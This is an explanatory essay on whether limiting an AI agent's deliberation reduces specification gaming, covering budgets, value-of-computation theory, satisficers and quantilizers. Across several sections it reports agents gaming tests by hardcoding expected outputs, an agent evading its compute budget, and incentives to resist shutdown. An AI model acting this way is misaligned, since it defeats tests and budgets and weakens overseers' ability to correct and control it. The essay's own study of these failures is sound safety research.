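# Whether limiting an agent's deliberation makes open-ended optimisation safer

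## What it means to limit deliberation, and which risks the limit is meant to reduce

Limiting deliberation means restricting the computation that an artificial agent does to choose its actions, not the actions themselves. An agent that searches very hard for the plan with the highest score may find one that exploits a mistake in the scoring, or one that goes to absurd lengths for a tiny gain. Some AI safety researchers have suggested that such an agent would be safer if it searched less.

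In this literature, an agent is any system that takes in observations and picks actions, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot, or a language model that writes and runs code. Its policy is the rule that picks its next action based on what it has observed. Reward is a number the agent receives after acting, and the objective is the quantity the agent tries to make large, usually the sum of the rewards it expects. The textbook agent lists the available actions, estimates the objective for each, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Deliberation is this process of listing, estimating and comparing.

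Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want (the true objective), so they give the agent an imperfect measure of it, called a proxy. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the everyday examples of people who care about health but count steps, or care about good research but count citations. Where the proxy and the true objective differ, an agent can score well by means its designers never intended, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. The worry is greatest when the optimisation is open-ended, meaning that the agent always finds further effort worthwhile.

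### Kinds of limit

The simplest limit is a budget, which is a hard cap on steps, samples, time or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains a language model to answer questions using at most B calls to a search engine. Each call uses one unit of the budget, and when none are left the model can still reason before it answers but can't search. Leaving the reasoning uncounted makes sense there, because the searches account for most of the expense. When the aim is safety, the choice of what to count matters more, because a cap does not limit anything it leaves uncounted, such as the reasoning in this case.

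A designer can also penalise each unit of deliberation instead of setting a ceiling, so that the agent should stop when more thinking is likely to improve the decision by less than the penalty. Crude penalties can backfire. *SAAS* (2026), which deals with language models that search the web too much, describes training a model with a fixed penalty on searches. The model stopped making searches it needed, and its performance collapsed late in training. The paper reasonably classes this as reward hacking, because the penalty was another proxy and the model learned to score well on it.

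A "good enough" threshold and a cap on selectivity both limit how picky an agent can be. An agent with a threshold, called a satisficer, accepts any option that meets it. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top 1% of ordinary options, while a maximiser picks the best option. Selectivity and computation usually rise together, because an agent that has looked at a million plans can be pickier than one that has looked at ten. But an agent that has memorised an exploit can choose an extreme plan with hardly any computation, and another could spend a whole day checking one ordinary plan for side effects.

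The agent can also have a short planning horizon. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, the agent learns to maximise $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $r_0$ is the immediate reward and $\gamma$ sets the weight on later ones. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward remains. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains agents this way and replaces the lost foresight with an overseer's judgement of how useful each step will be later. In one set-up, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training teaches it to write weak tests, because they make the later reward easy to earn. With a one-step horizon, the later reward no longer gives it a reason to do so.

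This last limit applies to training, and the trained model may still think for as long as before when it acts. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) also proposes a limit on training. It calls for a principled limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI, by stopping training early or by restricting what the model can represent. Training a model less is different from having it deliberate less per decision, even if many of the arguments for them overlap.

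### Limits on thinking and limits on goals

Instead of limiting an agent's deliberation, designers could give it a small task. Yudkowsky (2016) suggests in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* that a system carrying out short-term tasks set by its users might be safer than one that directs itself and engages in long-term strategy. But an agent can still put a lot of effort into a small task. The standard example, from *Mild optimization*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, is an agent told to paint one car pink.

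Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Painting more cars can't raise utility above 1. But the agent is never quite certain of the outcome, so it maximises expected utility, which here equals the probability that at least one car is pink. It therefore prefers a plan with a probability of 0.9999 to one with 0.999. The agent can add a second coat, paint a second car in case the first burns, or post a guard on the garage, and each precaution raises the probability slightly. More generally, according to Arbital, if for every plan there is a slightly better one that uses one more erg of energy, the agent has sufficient reason to use up all the energy there is.

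*Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) talk, makes the same argument with the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*. The broom has to fill one cauldron. Even when it is 99.9% confident that the cauldron is full, it uses its spare buckets to fetch more water in case of a leak.

A penalty on computation restrains an agent only when raising its probability of success takes more planning. If going from 0.999 to 0.9999 is worth 0.0009 units of utility and another round of planning carries a penalty of 0.001, the agent stops planning. But the broom can keep fetching buckets without further planning, because that is already its plan. Restraining it requires either a penalty on the action itself or an agent that accepts a plan that is good enough. Even a threshold for "good enough" leaves a gap, because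 a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also meets a threshold of 0.95.

Penalising side effects is another, separate remedy. An agent with such a penalty tries to paint the car while changing as little else as possible, and it may pursue that aim just as excessively, reducing its measured impact down to the twentieth decimal place. If the impact measure has a flaw, an agent that optimises hard will tend to find it. The MIRI talk therefore treats "don't try too hard" and avoiding large unforeseen consequences as separate research problems. Arbital recommends an agent with both properties, because mild optimisation puts less optimisation pressure on a faulty impact measure.

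### Three routes to harm

The harm that people most often have in mind comes from search that exploits errors in the proxy. A Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the fall in the true objective that follows when an agent optimises a proxy past some point. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define the term more broadly, as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy under optimisation, and distinguish four types:

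- Regressional: choosing the highest proxy scores also means choosing the largest errors in the proxy.
- Extremal: extreme scores turn up in unusual conditions, where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: acting on the proxy fails to move the goal, as when a model writes longer answers because length used to go along with quality, an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).
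- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, manipulates the proxy.

Limiting search helps more against some of these than others. In the simplest regressional case, the proxy equals the true value plus random error, and the true value and the error are normally distributed around zero with equal variance. An option that scores 4 on the proxy then has an expected true value of 2, and an option that scores 2 has an expected true value of 1. The designers should prefer the first option even though its true value will, on average, fall short of its score, and stopping the search before finding it would leave them with a worse option on average.

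So the case for a limit has to rest on the other types. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, say that the four types tend to appear in order as optimisation power increases, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If they are right, a limit could stop an agent after it has gained most of the benefit but before the worst failures occur. They also warn that the extremal type can appear abruptly, even when the proxy looks perfectly sound under weak optimisation.

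A small example from Neth illustrates the pattern. The world has two good features, happiness x and beauty y. The true objective is x + y, and limited resources require that $2^x + 2^y$ stay at or below 20. The proxy measures happiness alone. At the start x and y are both 3, so the true objective is 6, and some resources are unused. If the agent uses those first, it can raise x to about 3.58 without reducing beauty, which brings the true objective to 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64. After that, every gain in happiness reduces beauty. At x = 4 the true objective is back at 6, and by the time the agent has maximised its proxy, beauty is zero and the true objective is about 4.25. An agent that ran out of budget around x = 3.6 would have served its designers much better. Neth is careful not to generalise too far from this example, and points out that from a start of x = y = 2, with a total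 of 4, even full optimisation of the proxy brings a slight improvement.

In the toy world, the peak is visible. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point of a real system in advance, since that would require a mathematical description of the true objective, and they conclude that a limit is necessary. The same premise also weakens their case, because designers who cannot find the breaking point cannot know that their limit lies below it.

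The pink car and the broom are examples of endless resource use, which can happen without the agent fooling any measurement, since the car really is pink. The agent does damage through what it consumes and guards in pursuit of certainty, and its objective counts none of this as a loss. The MIRI talk adds that an agent has an incentive to prevent its shutdown if it can predict lower scores afterwards. Researchers disagree about how general such incentives are. Maier and colleagues rely on them, but cite the philosopher David Thorstad among those who doubt that they are inevitable.

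Harm can also come from a system planning towards goals it acquired in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers the case in which a trained network is itself an optimiser, with an internal search and an internal objective that may differ from the one it was trained on. The paper warns that safety properties of the training objective may then not carry over to the network. Capping the search that designers wrote does not limit a search that training has produced inside the network.

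### How a limit could help

Limiting deliberation is meant to reduce proxy exploitation by ending the search before it reaches a harmful plan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's survey of its safety research, gives the intuition that discovering reward hacking takes more optimisation pressure than discovering the behaviour the designers want. That is an empirical claim about particular tasks, and for some tasks it looks false. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes coding agents that pass tests by writing the expected outputs straight into the program. This is often less work than solving the problem, so a tight limit on deliberation might leave cheating as the only plan the agent can complete. A short horizon has a similar limitation. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot cure hacks that take a single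 step, such as telling users what they already believe.

A limit counters the pursuit of certainty by making the last small gain in probability not worth pursuing, or by letting the agent settle for less, though, as with the broom, the agent may still keep repeating an action that takes little effort. A limit does least against acquired goals. A cap on written reasoning could make a model worse at long plans, whatever the plans are for, but it would leave the goal in place. It also would not count latent planning, which happens in the network's internal activations and never appears in the text. The cap could also make oversight harder. Written reasoning is valuable, according to the DeepMind survey, because people and monitoring systems can read it, and a model that writes less gives them less to read.

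### The hypothesis and its two tests

The strongest version of the hypothesis is that, on many important tasks, a search finds useful plans early and harmful ones late. If so, an agent that stops in between would keep most of its usefulness and lose most of its capacity for harm. Its designers would not have to recognise the harmful plans or even imagine them. This is the main attraction, because most other remedies depend on somebody noticing the bad behaviour and penalising it.

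Such a limit has to reduce harm by a larger proportion than it reduces usefulness. If it halves both, the designers could have had the same result by running the unlimited agent on half as many tasks. The DeepMind survey predicted in April 2025 that thresholds and selectivity caps would significantly reduce performance because they restrict all planning and execution, and it doubted that the safety gain would justify the loss. By the survey's own account, most of these designs had not yet been tried on frontier systems. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, provides some evidence on the other side, having found that longer search did not reliably remove reward hacking and often made the severe cases worse.

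The limit also has to stay in force. Training may move the planning somewhere the limit does not cover, and an agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor may leave the limit out. An agent can also evade the limit by using computation that isn't counted. In *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI systems that do AI research, an agent found a way to run models outside its set budget.

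## The theory of when an agent should stop thinking

The theory of limited deliberation began as a theory of efficiency. Computers were slow, decisions had deadlines, and a chess program that spent its time on the wrong lines of play lost games. Researchers devised a stopping rule under which an agent keeps thinking as long as the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the time and computation the thinking takes. Whether this rule makes an agent safer is a separate question, because the researchers assumed the agent already had the right objective.

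### From Simon and Good to the value of computation

The economist Herbert Simon studied decision makers with limited time and powers of deliberation. His best-known design is the satisficer, whose threshold he called an "aspiration level". In 1968 the statistician I. J. Good proposed instead that a chess program choose its calculations by how much each was expected to improve the move. He later used the name "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility while accounting for the resources used in deliberation. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, find much the same idea in a 1976 remark by Simon about seeking the best decision after accounting for the computation needed to reach it.

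The two designs behave differently when computation takes few resources. If thinking took none, a satisficer would still stop at the first option that met its required level, while Good's agent would continue until no further thought could change its choice.

Later theory built on Good's version. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, considered systems that lack the computing power to finish a complete analysis, and proposed weighing the benefit of more computation against the drawbacks of acting on a partial result. Two years later, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman defined an expected value of computation in *Reflection and action under scarce resources*. Their system needs only a rough idea of how such calculations tend to progress, which it can learn from experience, rather than advance knowledge of a calculation's result. Around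 the same time, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the idea to game-playing programs.

Russell and Wefald's definition, as Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, restate it, goes roughly as follows. Let b be the agent's present beliefs, and let U(b) be the expected utility of the action that looks best on those beliefs. The value of performing a computation k is then

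$$\mathrm{VOC}(k, b) = \mathbb{E}[U(b')] - U(b) - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]$$

where b′ stands for the beliefs the agent will hold when it finally stops, assuming that it performs k and then carries on in the best possible way. The cost covers k and everything after it. The agent performs the computation with the highest value, and acts once no computation has a positive value.

A computation has value only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose a chess player gives a pawn move a 60% chance of winning and a bishop move 55%. Ten minutes of analysis has a one-in-five chance of showing that the bishop move would really win 75% of the time, and will otherwise show that it would win 50% of the time. The analysis would therefore gain the player 15 percentage points one time in five, or 3 points on average. If using ten minutes of clock time lowers the player's chance of winning by 1 point,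 the player should do the analysis. But if the analysis could only move the bishop's figure between 50% and 59%, it would be worth nothing, because the player would move the pawn either way.

### The metalevel decision problem

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, treat the choice between thinking and acting as a decision problem in its own right, one level above the original, and call it the metalevel decision problem. The agent has several options with unknown utilities $U_1, \dots, U_k$, and a stock of computations that return evidence about them. In a game, a computation might be one simulated continuation from the current position. At every point the agent can do one of two things. It can perform a computation, pay a cost c, and add the result to its evidence. Or it can stop and take the option with the highest expected utility on the evidence so far, where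 $\mu_i(s)$ is the estimate for option i given evidence s. If N is the number of computations it performs before stopping, the agent tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu_i(S_N) - cN\right]$$

where $S_N$ is the evidence it has at the end.

This differs from the better-known bandit problem, in which a gambler learns about slot machines by playing them. Bad pulls lose real money, so good bandit strategies soon abandon a machine that looks poor. Simulating a bad outcome takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so an agent that is only thinking is freer to investigate options that look poor. Bandit strategies also have no stopping rule, since their designers assume an endless series of pulls.

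How long will the agent think? Hay and colleagues prove that under the best policy the average number of computations satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \le \frac{1}{c}\left(\mathbb{E}[\max_i U_i] - \max_i \mu_i(s)\right)$$

The quantity in brackets is the value of perfect information, which is what the agent would expect to gain if an oracle revealed every utility before it chose. The agent could stop now with an expected utility of $\max_i \mu_i(s)$, so the best policy must do at least as well. No amount of thinking can make its final choice better, on average, than the choice it would make with perfect information, so its expected utility is at most $\mathbb{E}[\max_i U_i]$ minus the expected deduction for thinking, $c\,\mathbb{E}[N]$. Under the best policy, $c\,\mathbb{E}[N]$ therefore cannot exceed $\mathbb{E}[\max_i U_i] - \max_i \mu_i(s)$.

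So the best policy stops sooner or later with probability one. (In their introduction Hay and colleagues write that an optimal policy can "compute forever", but by their own theorem the probability of that is zero.)

The one-armed Bernoulli problem, as Hay and colleagues call it, is a simple case that gives a firmer limit. The agent chooses between a familiar option, which succeeds with known probability λ, and an unfamiliar one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each computation simulates the unfamiliar option once. After s successes in n simulations, the agent's estimate of the success rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Later simulations move this estimate much less than early ones. If the first simulation succeeds, the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.667. After 50 successes in 100 simulations, another success raises it from 0.5 to 0.505.

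One more simulation is worth most when the two options look equally good, because then the slightest shift changes the choice. In that position a success has probability λ and raises the estimate by (1 − λ)/(n + 3), while after a failure the agent takes the familiar option and loses nothing. The expected gain from the simulation is therefore λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3). Once this is no greater than c, no single simulation is worth its price, and as n only ever increases, none will be worth its price later. Hay and colleagues prove that under this condition even the best policy must stop. Solving for n gives a maximum of λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations. The maximum is largest when λ is one half, where it equals

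$$\frac{1}{4c} - 3$$

At a cost of 0.001 per simulation the agent can run at most 247 simulations, and at 0.0001 at most 2,497.

The general bound also limits the average number of simulations here. When λ is one half, an agent that knew the unfamiliar option's true success rate would pick the better option and expect 0.625 instead of 0.5. Perfect information is worth the difference, 0.125, so if each simulation subtracts 0.001 from the agent's utility, the agent runs at most 125 simulations on average.

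### Looking one step ahead

To find the true value of a computation, the agent has to consider everything it might compute afterwards. A common shortcut is to evaluate each computation as if it were the last. The resulting "myopic" policy tends to stop too early, because it often takes more than one piece of evidence to change a decision.

In the one-armed problem, a myopic agent, which considers only the next simulation, can stop too early. Suppose the familiar option succeeds half the time and the unfamiliar one has succeeded once in three simulations, so that its estimated success rate is 2/5. One more success would raise the estimate to 3/6, which only ties with the familiar option. A single simulation therefore can't improve the decision, and the myopic agent stops, however small the penalty for simulating. But two successes in a row, which have a probability of 0.2, would raise the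 estimate to 4/7, or about 0.571. A plan to run two simulations, giving up if the first one fails, therefore gains about 0.014 on average. With a penalty of 0.001 per simulation, the plan's average penalty is 0.0014, about a tenth of the gain the myopic agent misses.

The myopic policy can stop computing too early but never too late. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever it would continue, the best policy would too. When they tested several policies on problems with 25 options, the myopic policy's performance levelled off because it quickly reached positions where no single computation could change its choice.

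How much this matters depends on how much each computation reduces the agent's payoff. Callaway and colleagues tested the one-step estimate on a task in which an agent predicts one of two outcomes, such as whether a share price will rise or fall. A correct prediction earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and the agent can buy up to 29 pieces of evidence first. When each piece cost 0.1, the one-step estimate captured the true value of a computation almost perfectly. At 0.001 it was less accurate, and the value of perfect information was the better guide. Callaway and colleagues also trained a policy that weighs both measures. At every price where the best policy bought more than one piece of evidence, the trained policy outperformed the myopic policy, which uses only the one-step estimate, by between 7% and 36%. The one-step estimate is exactly right when each computation helps less than the one before.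 Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, show that the single-step assumption behind it fails in general, yet their Othello program, built on that assumption, soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions.

An agent that expects to think later also has a reason to prefer situations with many options. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, give the example of two rooms, one with two boxes and the other with five, each box holding an unknown sum of money. You choose a room and then open one box. The rooms are equally good if you can't look inside the boxes first, but the room with five is better if you can look once you have entered. With sums spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of two boxes averages 67 and the best of five averages 83. Limiting the agent's later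 thinking weakens its reason to prefer many options, a side benefit that researchers studying efficiency had no cause to look for. The agent may still want to keep its options open for other reasons.

The one-armed problem has a fixed maximum number of simulations, but other problems do not. Hay and colleagues describe one in which the familiar option again succeeds half the time, while the unfamiliar one has a success rate of either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Each success doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each failure halves them, so only the difference between successes and failures matters. With a penalty of 0.005 per simulation, the best policy continues while the difference is −1, 0 or 1 and stops when it reaches 2 in either direction. Each pair of simulations has a 4/9 chance of producing one success and one failure, which puts the agent back where it began (Hay and colleagues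 print 1/3, but the two orders have a probability of 2/9 each). The agent runs 3.6 simulations on average, and about 3 times in 10,000 it is still undecided after 20. It has some chance of exceeding any given number. A designer who needs a guaranteed maximum has to add a limit on the number of simulations to the penalty for each one. The formalism allows this, since the agent can treat the number remaining as part of its situation.

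### Plans that can be interrupted

An agent often does not control when it has to act. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, imagine a robot beside a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and somebody behind it puts objects on at irregular intervals. The robot must classify each object before it reaches the end. The longer it studies the image, the more likely it is to be right, but a correct answer that arrives too late is no better than none.

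Dean and Boddy coined the term "anytime algorithm" for the kind of procedure such a robot needs. A system can suspend and resume it with negligible overhead, or stop it at any moment and still get an answer, and the answers improve in some regular way over time. They describe this improvement with a performance profile, a curve of expected quality against time. Some procedures yield their whole result only when they finish. Others improve steadily up to a ceiling, or quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If improvement slows in this last way and several objects are on the belt together, the robot should give its next moment of thought to the object whose curve is steepest at that point, among those it still has time to deal with.

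Many useful procedures need to know in advance how long they have, and may return no result if stopped early. Zilberstein and colleagues call these contract algorithms. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* shows how to arrange a series of them so that the whole series is interruptible.

Russell and Subramanian use a simple method to make any fixed-time planner interruptible. They run it with a limit of 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keep the best answer. If the interruption comes just before the 15th second, the 8-second run has not finished, and the longest completed run had 4 seconds. In the worst case, then, the longest completed run has had slightly more than a quarter of the elapsed time. A machine four times as fast makes up the difference, which is a fairly modest requirement.

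When the system does control the stopping time, it can fix the time in advance from the performance profile or monitor the answer as it improves and decide then. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (2001) treats the choice between continuing and acting on the current solution as a problem for dynamic programming, which works backwards from the possible end states. Monitoring helps when individual runs differ from the average. If a route planner usually needs ten seconds to find a good route but has an excellent one after four, it should stop then. If it still has only a poor route after ten, it should perhaps continue. Checking also takes time, so the system has to decide how often to check. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, surveys the harder case of a system built from several anytime algorithms, which must divide its time among them.

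This theory depends on a measure of quality that the system can consult. One of Dean and Boddy's stated assumptions is that utility never falls as deliberation time increases. That is reasonable for a robot sorting objects, but for an agent with a faulty proxy it rules out the problem that a limit on deliberation is supposed to solve, which is that more deliberation can make the outcome worse.

### Judging the whole program

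Good's rule runs into a regress, because deciding what to think about is itself thinking and takes time. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, cites a proof that, for a general class of problems, reasoning optimally about one's reasoning is harder than the original reasoning. He suggests that with a good planner, perfect control of deliberation will probably do worse than no control, since it uses more computation to reach the same decision. Some control can do better than both if it takes little computation.

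The regress matters for a safety limit because the metalevel problem subtracts c from the agent's utility for each simulation, but subtracts nothing for working out which simulation to run, or whether to run one. If a designer uses the formula unchanged, an agent could do a great deal of planning in that uncounted step.

Russell and Subramanian's answer is to stop judging single decisions. A perfectly rational agent would take the best action at every instant, which no real machine can do, because choosing takes time. A weaker standard requires the agent to find, in the end, the action that would have been right when it started. A chess program can meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long over a move. Russell and Subramanian propose *bounded optimality* instead. Take a machine M, the set of all programs it can run, and the range of environments E that the agent may face. The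 bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l} V(l, M, E)$$

where V is the expected utility of what happens when program l runs on machine M in those environments. Time spent thinking needs no separate price, because its effects already show up in what happens. A chess program that loses on time has lost the game.

Russell and Subramanian work through a small example. A machine can run three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is known to be at 10 seconds, the best program runs only the third. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in those 10 seconds, the third procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected quality is 0.21. Running the first and then the second has an expected quality of 0.25, because there is a 50% chance that only the first finishes and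 a 30% chance that both do. They also simulated a mail-sorting machine that has to read each postcode before the next letter arrives. At the machine's best operating speed, an optimised sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

The part of the definition that matters for safety is the source of the utility, which Russell and Subramanian place outside the agent. They say that it defines the designer's problem and that the agent's program need not represent it. The best program could therefore search less than the machine allows. If the agent has to work with a faulty proxy, and searching hard on that proxy leads to what the designer considers a disaster, then a program that stops early scores higher on V than one that doesn't. Bounded optimality is the right standard for judging a limit on deliberation, and neither a fixed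 penalty on deliberation nor a budget is guaranteed to meet it.

But to find the best program by this standard, the designers need to evaluate V, the true objective they couldn't write down. One of Russell and Subramanian's theorems partly addresses this problem. It applies to an agent that learns its procedures and estimates their quality from experience. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, picking the program with the best estimated value loses at most 2ε compared with the best program available from those procedures, because the estimate may be up to ε too high for the chosen program and up to ε too low for the best one. When ε is small, optimising the proxy hard does little harm, and limiting search would only waste value. In extremal Goodhart cases, the guarantee fails because a few of the errors are enormous. Whether to limit deliberation therefore depends more on the size of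 the proxy's worst errors among the plans the agent can reach than on its average accuracy.

### What the stopping rule offers for safety

The rule does restrain one of the harms that worry safety researchers, the endless pursuit of certainty. Suppose an agent's utility can't exceed 1, its current plan has an expected utility of 0.999, and each computation reduces its utility by 0.001. By the bound of Hay and colleagues, the agent will perform at most one more computation on average. It thinks less as it gets closer to certainty. But as with the enchanted broom, the rule limits only the agent's thinking, not its actions.

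Much depends on the ceiling of 1. Hay and colleagues scale utilities to lie between 0 and 1, which is harmless in a proof, but it means that c measures the cost of a computation *relative to the stakes*. Multiply what the agent can win or lose by a thousand while leaving the price alone, and the effect is the same as dividing the price by a thousand. In the one-armed problem the maximum goes from 247 simulations to 249,997. An agent with a constant price on computation will think briefly about lunch and for a very long time about anything that it regards as momentous. In ordinary decision making this is sensible. As a safety measure it is badly placed, because the momentous decisions are also those where an exploit in the objective could do the most harm, and an open-ended objective, with no ceiling on what there is to gain, may allow the stakes to grow indefinitely. A budget does not have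 this weakness. Nor does a price that designers set as a fraction of the stakes, but the agent's objective then has to have a known range. (An agent able to lower c would also have a motive to do so, which belongs with the question of whether an agent would keep its limits.)

The stakes in the formula also depend on the agent's own beliefs. The value of perfect information is an expectation over those beliefs, so an agent that is confidently wrong assigns no value to finding out. A coding agent that has learned to write the expected outputs straight into a program may be almost certain that this will pass the tests, and under the rule it should then stop thinking and do it.

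An even more basic difficulty is that the rule ends deliberation when more thinking is no longer worthwhile as measured by the proxy. In Neth's toy world, the proxy counts happiness and ignores beauty. Happiness starts at 3 and can reach about 4.25. Suppose that each round of deliberation finds a plan that closes half of the remaining gap. Successive rounds then raise happiness by 0.62, 0.31, 0.16, 0.08 and so on.

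| Price per round | Rounds before stopping | Happiness | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.62 | 6.56 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 3.94 | 6.17 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 4.09 | 5.65 |

With a deliberation penalty of 0.1, the agent reasons correctly but leaves its designers worse off than if it had never started. With a penalty of 0.5, it stops close to the best attainable total of 6.64. The agent's own calculations do not show which penalty is better, because the gains in happiness shrink smoothly from round to round, with no sign that the true objective has begun to fall. The theory of the value of computation does not help the designers find where that happens. Monitoring the proxy would not help either, because it would show steady improvement throughout.

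The rule may not even reduce the total amount of thinking. Hay and colleagues built a version of it into a Go program, which stopped simulating when the estimated value of another simulation fell below a threshold and saved the unused simulations for later moves. At 10,000 simulations per move, the program won 64% of its games against the standard version by using more of its simulations on the positions where they would help most. If the objective were faulty, the same method would direct the search towards the plans with the biggest expected gain in the proxy, which might well include exploits. Because better allocation lets an agent do more with a given budget, designers who tighten the budget while improving the allocation may end up with as much optimisation as before. Training language models on estimates of the value of computation could likewise make them better at pursuing both sound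 and faulty objectives.

An anytime planner can be interrupted and still return the best answer it has found so far by its own measure, but that answer may be harmful. Callaway and colleagues give the example of an emergency manager who uses slow, noisy simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. One simulation may not be enough to establish that a city can safely stay put, although two or more might be. A manager who stops early falls back on whichever option looked best beforehand. If that was to leave people where they were, the time limit has made the decision more dangerous.

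The mail sorter has a better arrangement. Russell and Subramanian gave it an extra procedure that takes no time and sends the letter to a reject bin. If a deadline arrives before any network has finished, the letter goes there, which is a nuisance but does not jam the machine or misdirect the letter. The reject bin makes the early stop harmless, but the designers had to think of it, build it and give it a sensible score. Many tasks have an equivalent, such as handing the decision back to a person. Others, such as the emergency manager's, have none because doing nothing is also an action with consequences.

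A designer could also include harm explicitly in the metalevel problem, but the effect depends greatly on where it is included. In the tornado problem, harm is part of the outcome. The manager incurs a penalty for each evacuation and a much larger one for each damaged city that she failed to evacuate. The larger the second penalty, the more she can lose from a wrong decision, and the longer she should usually think. This helps when the danger comes from carelessness but is counterproductive when it comes from the search itself.

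To address the second kind of danger, the designers have to penalise the computations themselves. Suppose that each computation has a probability h of turning up an exploit that the agent will mistake for a good plan, and that acting on it would cause the designers a loss of L. Each computation then carries an expected loss of hL, which the designers can add to c. With c at 0.001, h at one in 10,000 and L at 100 times the value of a success, the total is 0.011 per computation, and the maximum number of simulations in the one-armed problem drops from 247 to about 20. The designers still don't have to recognise the exploits, but they do have to estimate h and L, and an error of a factor of ten in either makes the limit nearly ten times too loose or too tight. A constant penalty may also be unsuitable, because if harmful plans do tend to turn up late in a search, h starts low and rises, and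 the penalty is then too high for the early computations and too low for the later ones.

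## Satisficers, quantilizers and capped sampling

Satisficers and quantilizers limit how selective the agent can be among the plans it considers, rather than penalising computation. For quantilizers, a theorem bounds expected harm even if nobody can tell which plans are harmful.

### The gap in satisficing

A satisficer usually takes the first plan it finds that meets its threshold. Suppose it has to paint a car pink with at least a 0.95 chance of success. Buying a tin of paint and spraying the car would meet the threshold, and taking over the paint factory would too. The threshold gives the agent no reason to prefer the first plan.

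What the agent does therefore depends on the order in which it considers plans. If it starts with what people ordinarily do, it will probably reach the tin of paint first. If it looks for the highest-scoring plans first, it may well reach the factory first. Moving the threshold doesn't fix this. Raising it excludes mild plans and lowering it admits more of them, but the extreme plans remain allowed either way. Arbital points out that the same problem exists at many points inside an agent's reasoning, because wherever the agent needs a good option, taking the very best is often as easy as taking a good one at random.

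### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 paper. Her design specifies where the plans come from, which the satisficer leaves open. They come from a base distribution D, which gives each action a probability D(a). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, D might reflect how likely a person would be to take each action. The agent ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random. With q = 1, it imitates D. As q shrinks towards 0, it becomes a maximiser over the actions D allows.

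Picking at random from the top fraction means scaling up the probabilities there until they sum to 1. An action in the top fraction gets probability D(a)/q, an action below it gets 0, and one on the boundary gets something in between. So Q(a), the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, is never more than D(a)/q.

The guarantee follows in one line. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be any number from zero upwards. Then

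$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c]$$

An agent that picks from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times. This bound holds for every possible harm function, so the designers don't have to specify one.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee scores higher on the proxy. The guarantee must hold for every possible pattern of harm, including one where a single action causes all of it, so no action can have more than 1/q times its base probability. Under that cap, the agent gets the highest proxy score by doing what a quantilizer does, which is to give the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

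*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates these results in terms of true value, defined as the proxy score minus some hidden harm. If k is the average hidden harm under the base distribution D, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q. Suppose that proxy scores under D are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the top fraction q averages 1 − q/2, and that k is 0.02.

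| q | Expected proxy score | Worst-case hidden harm | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

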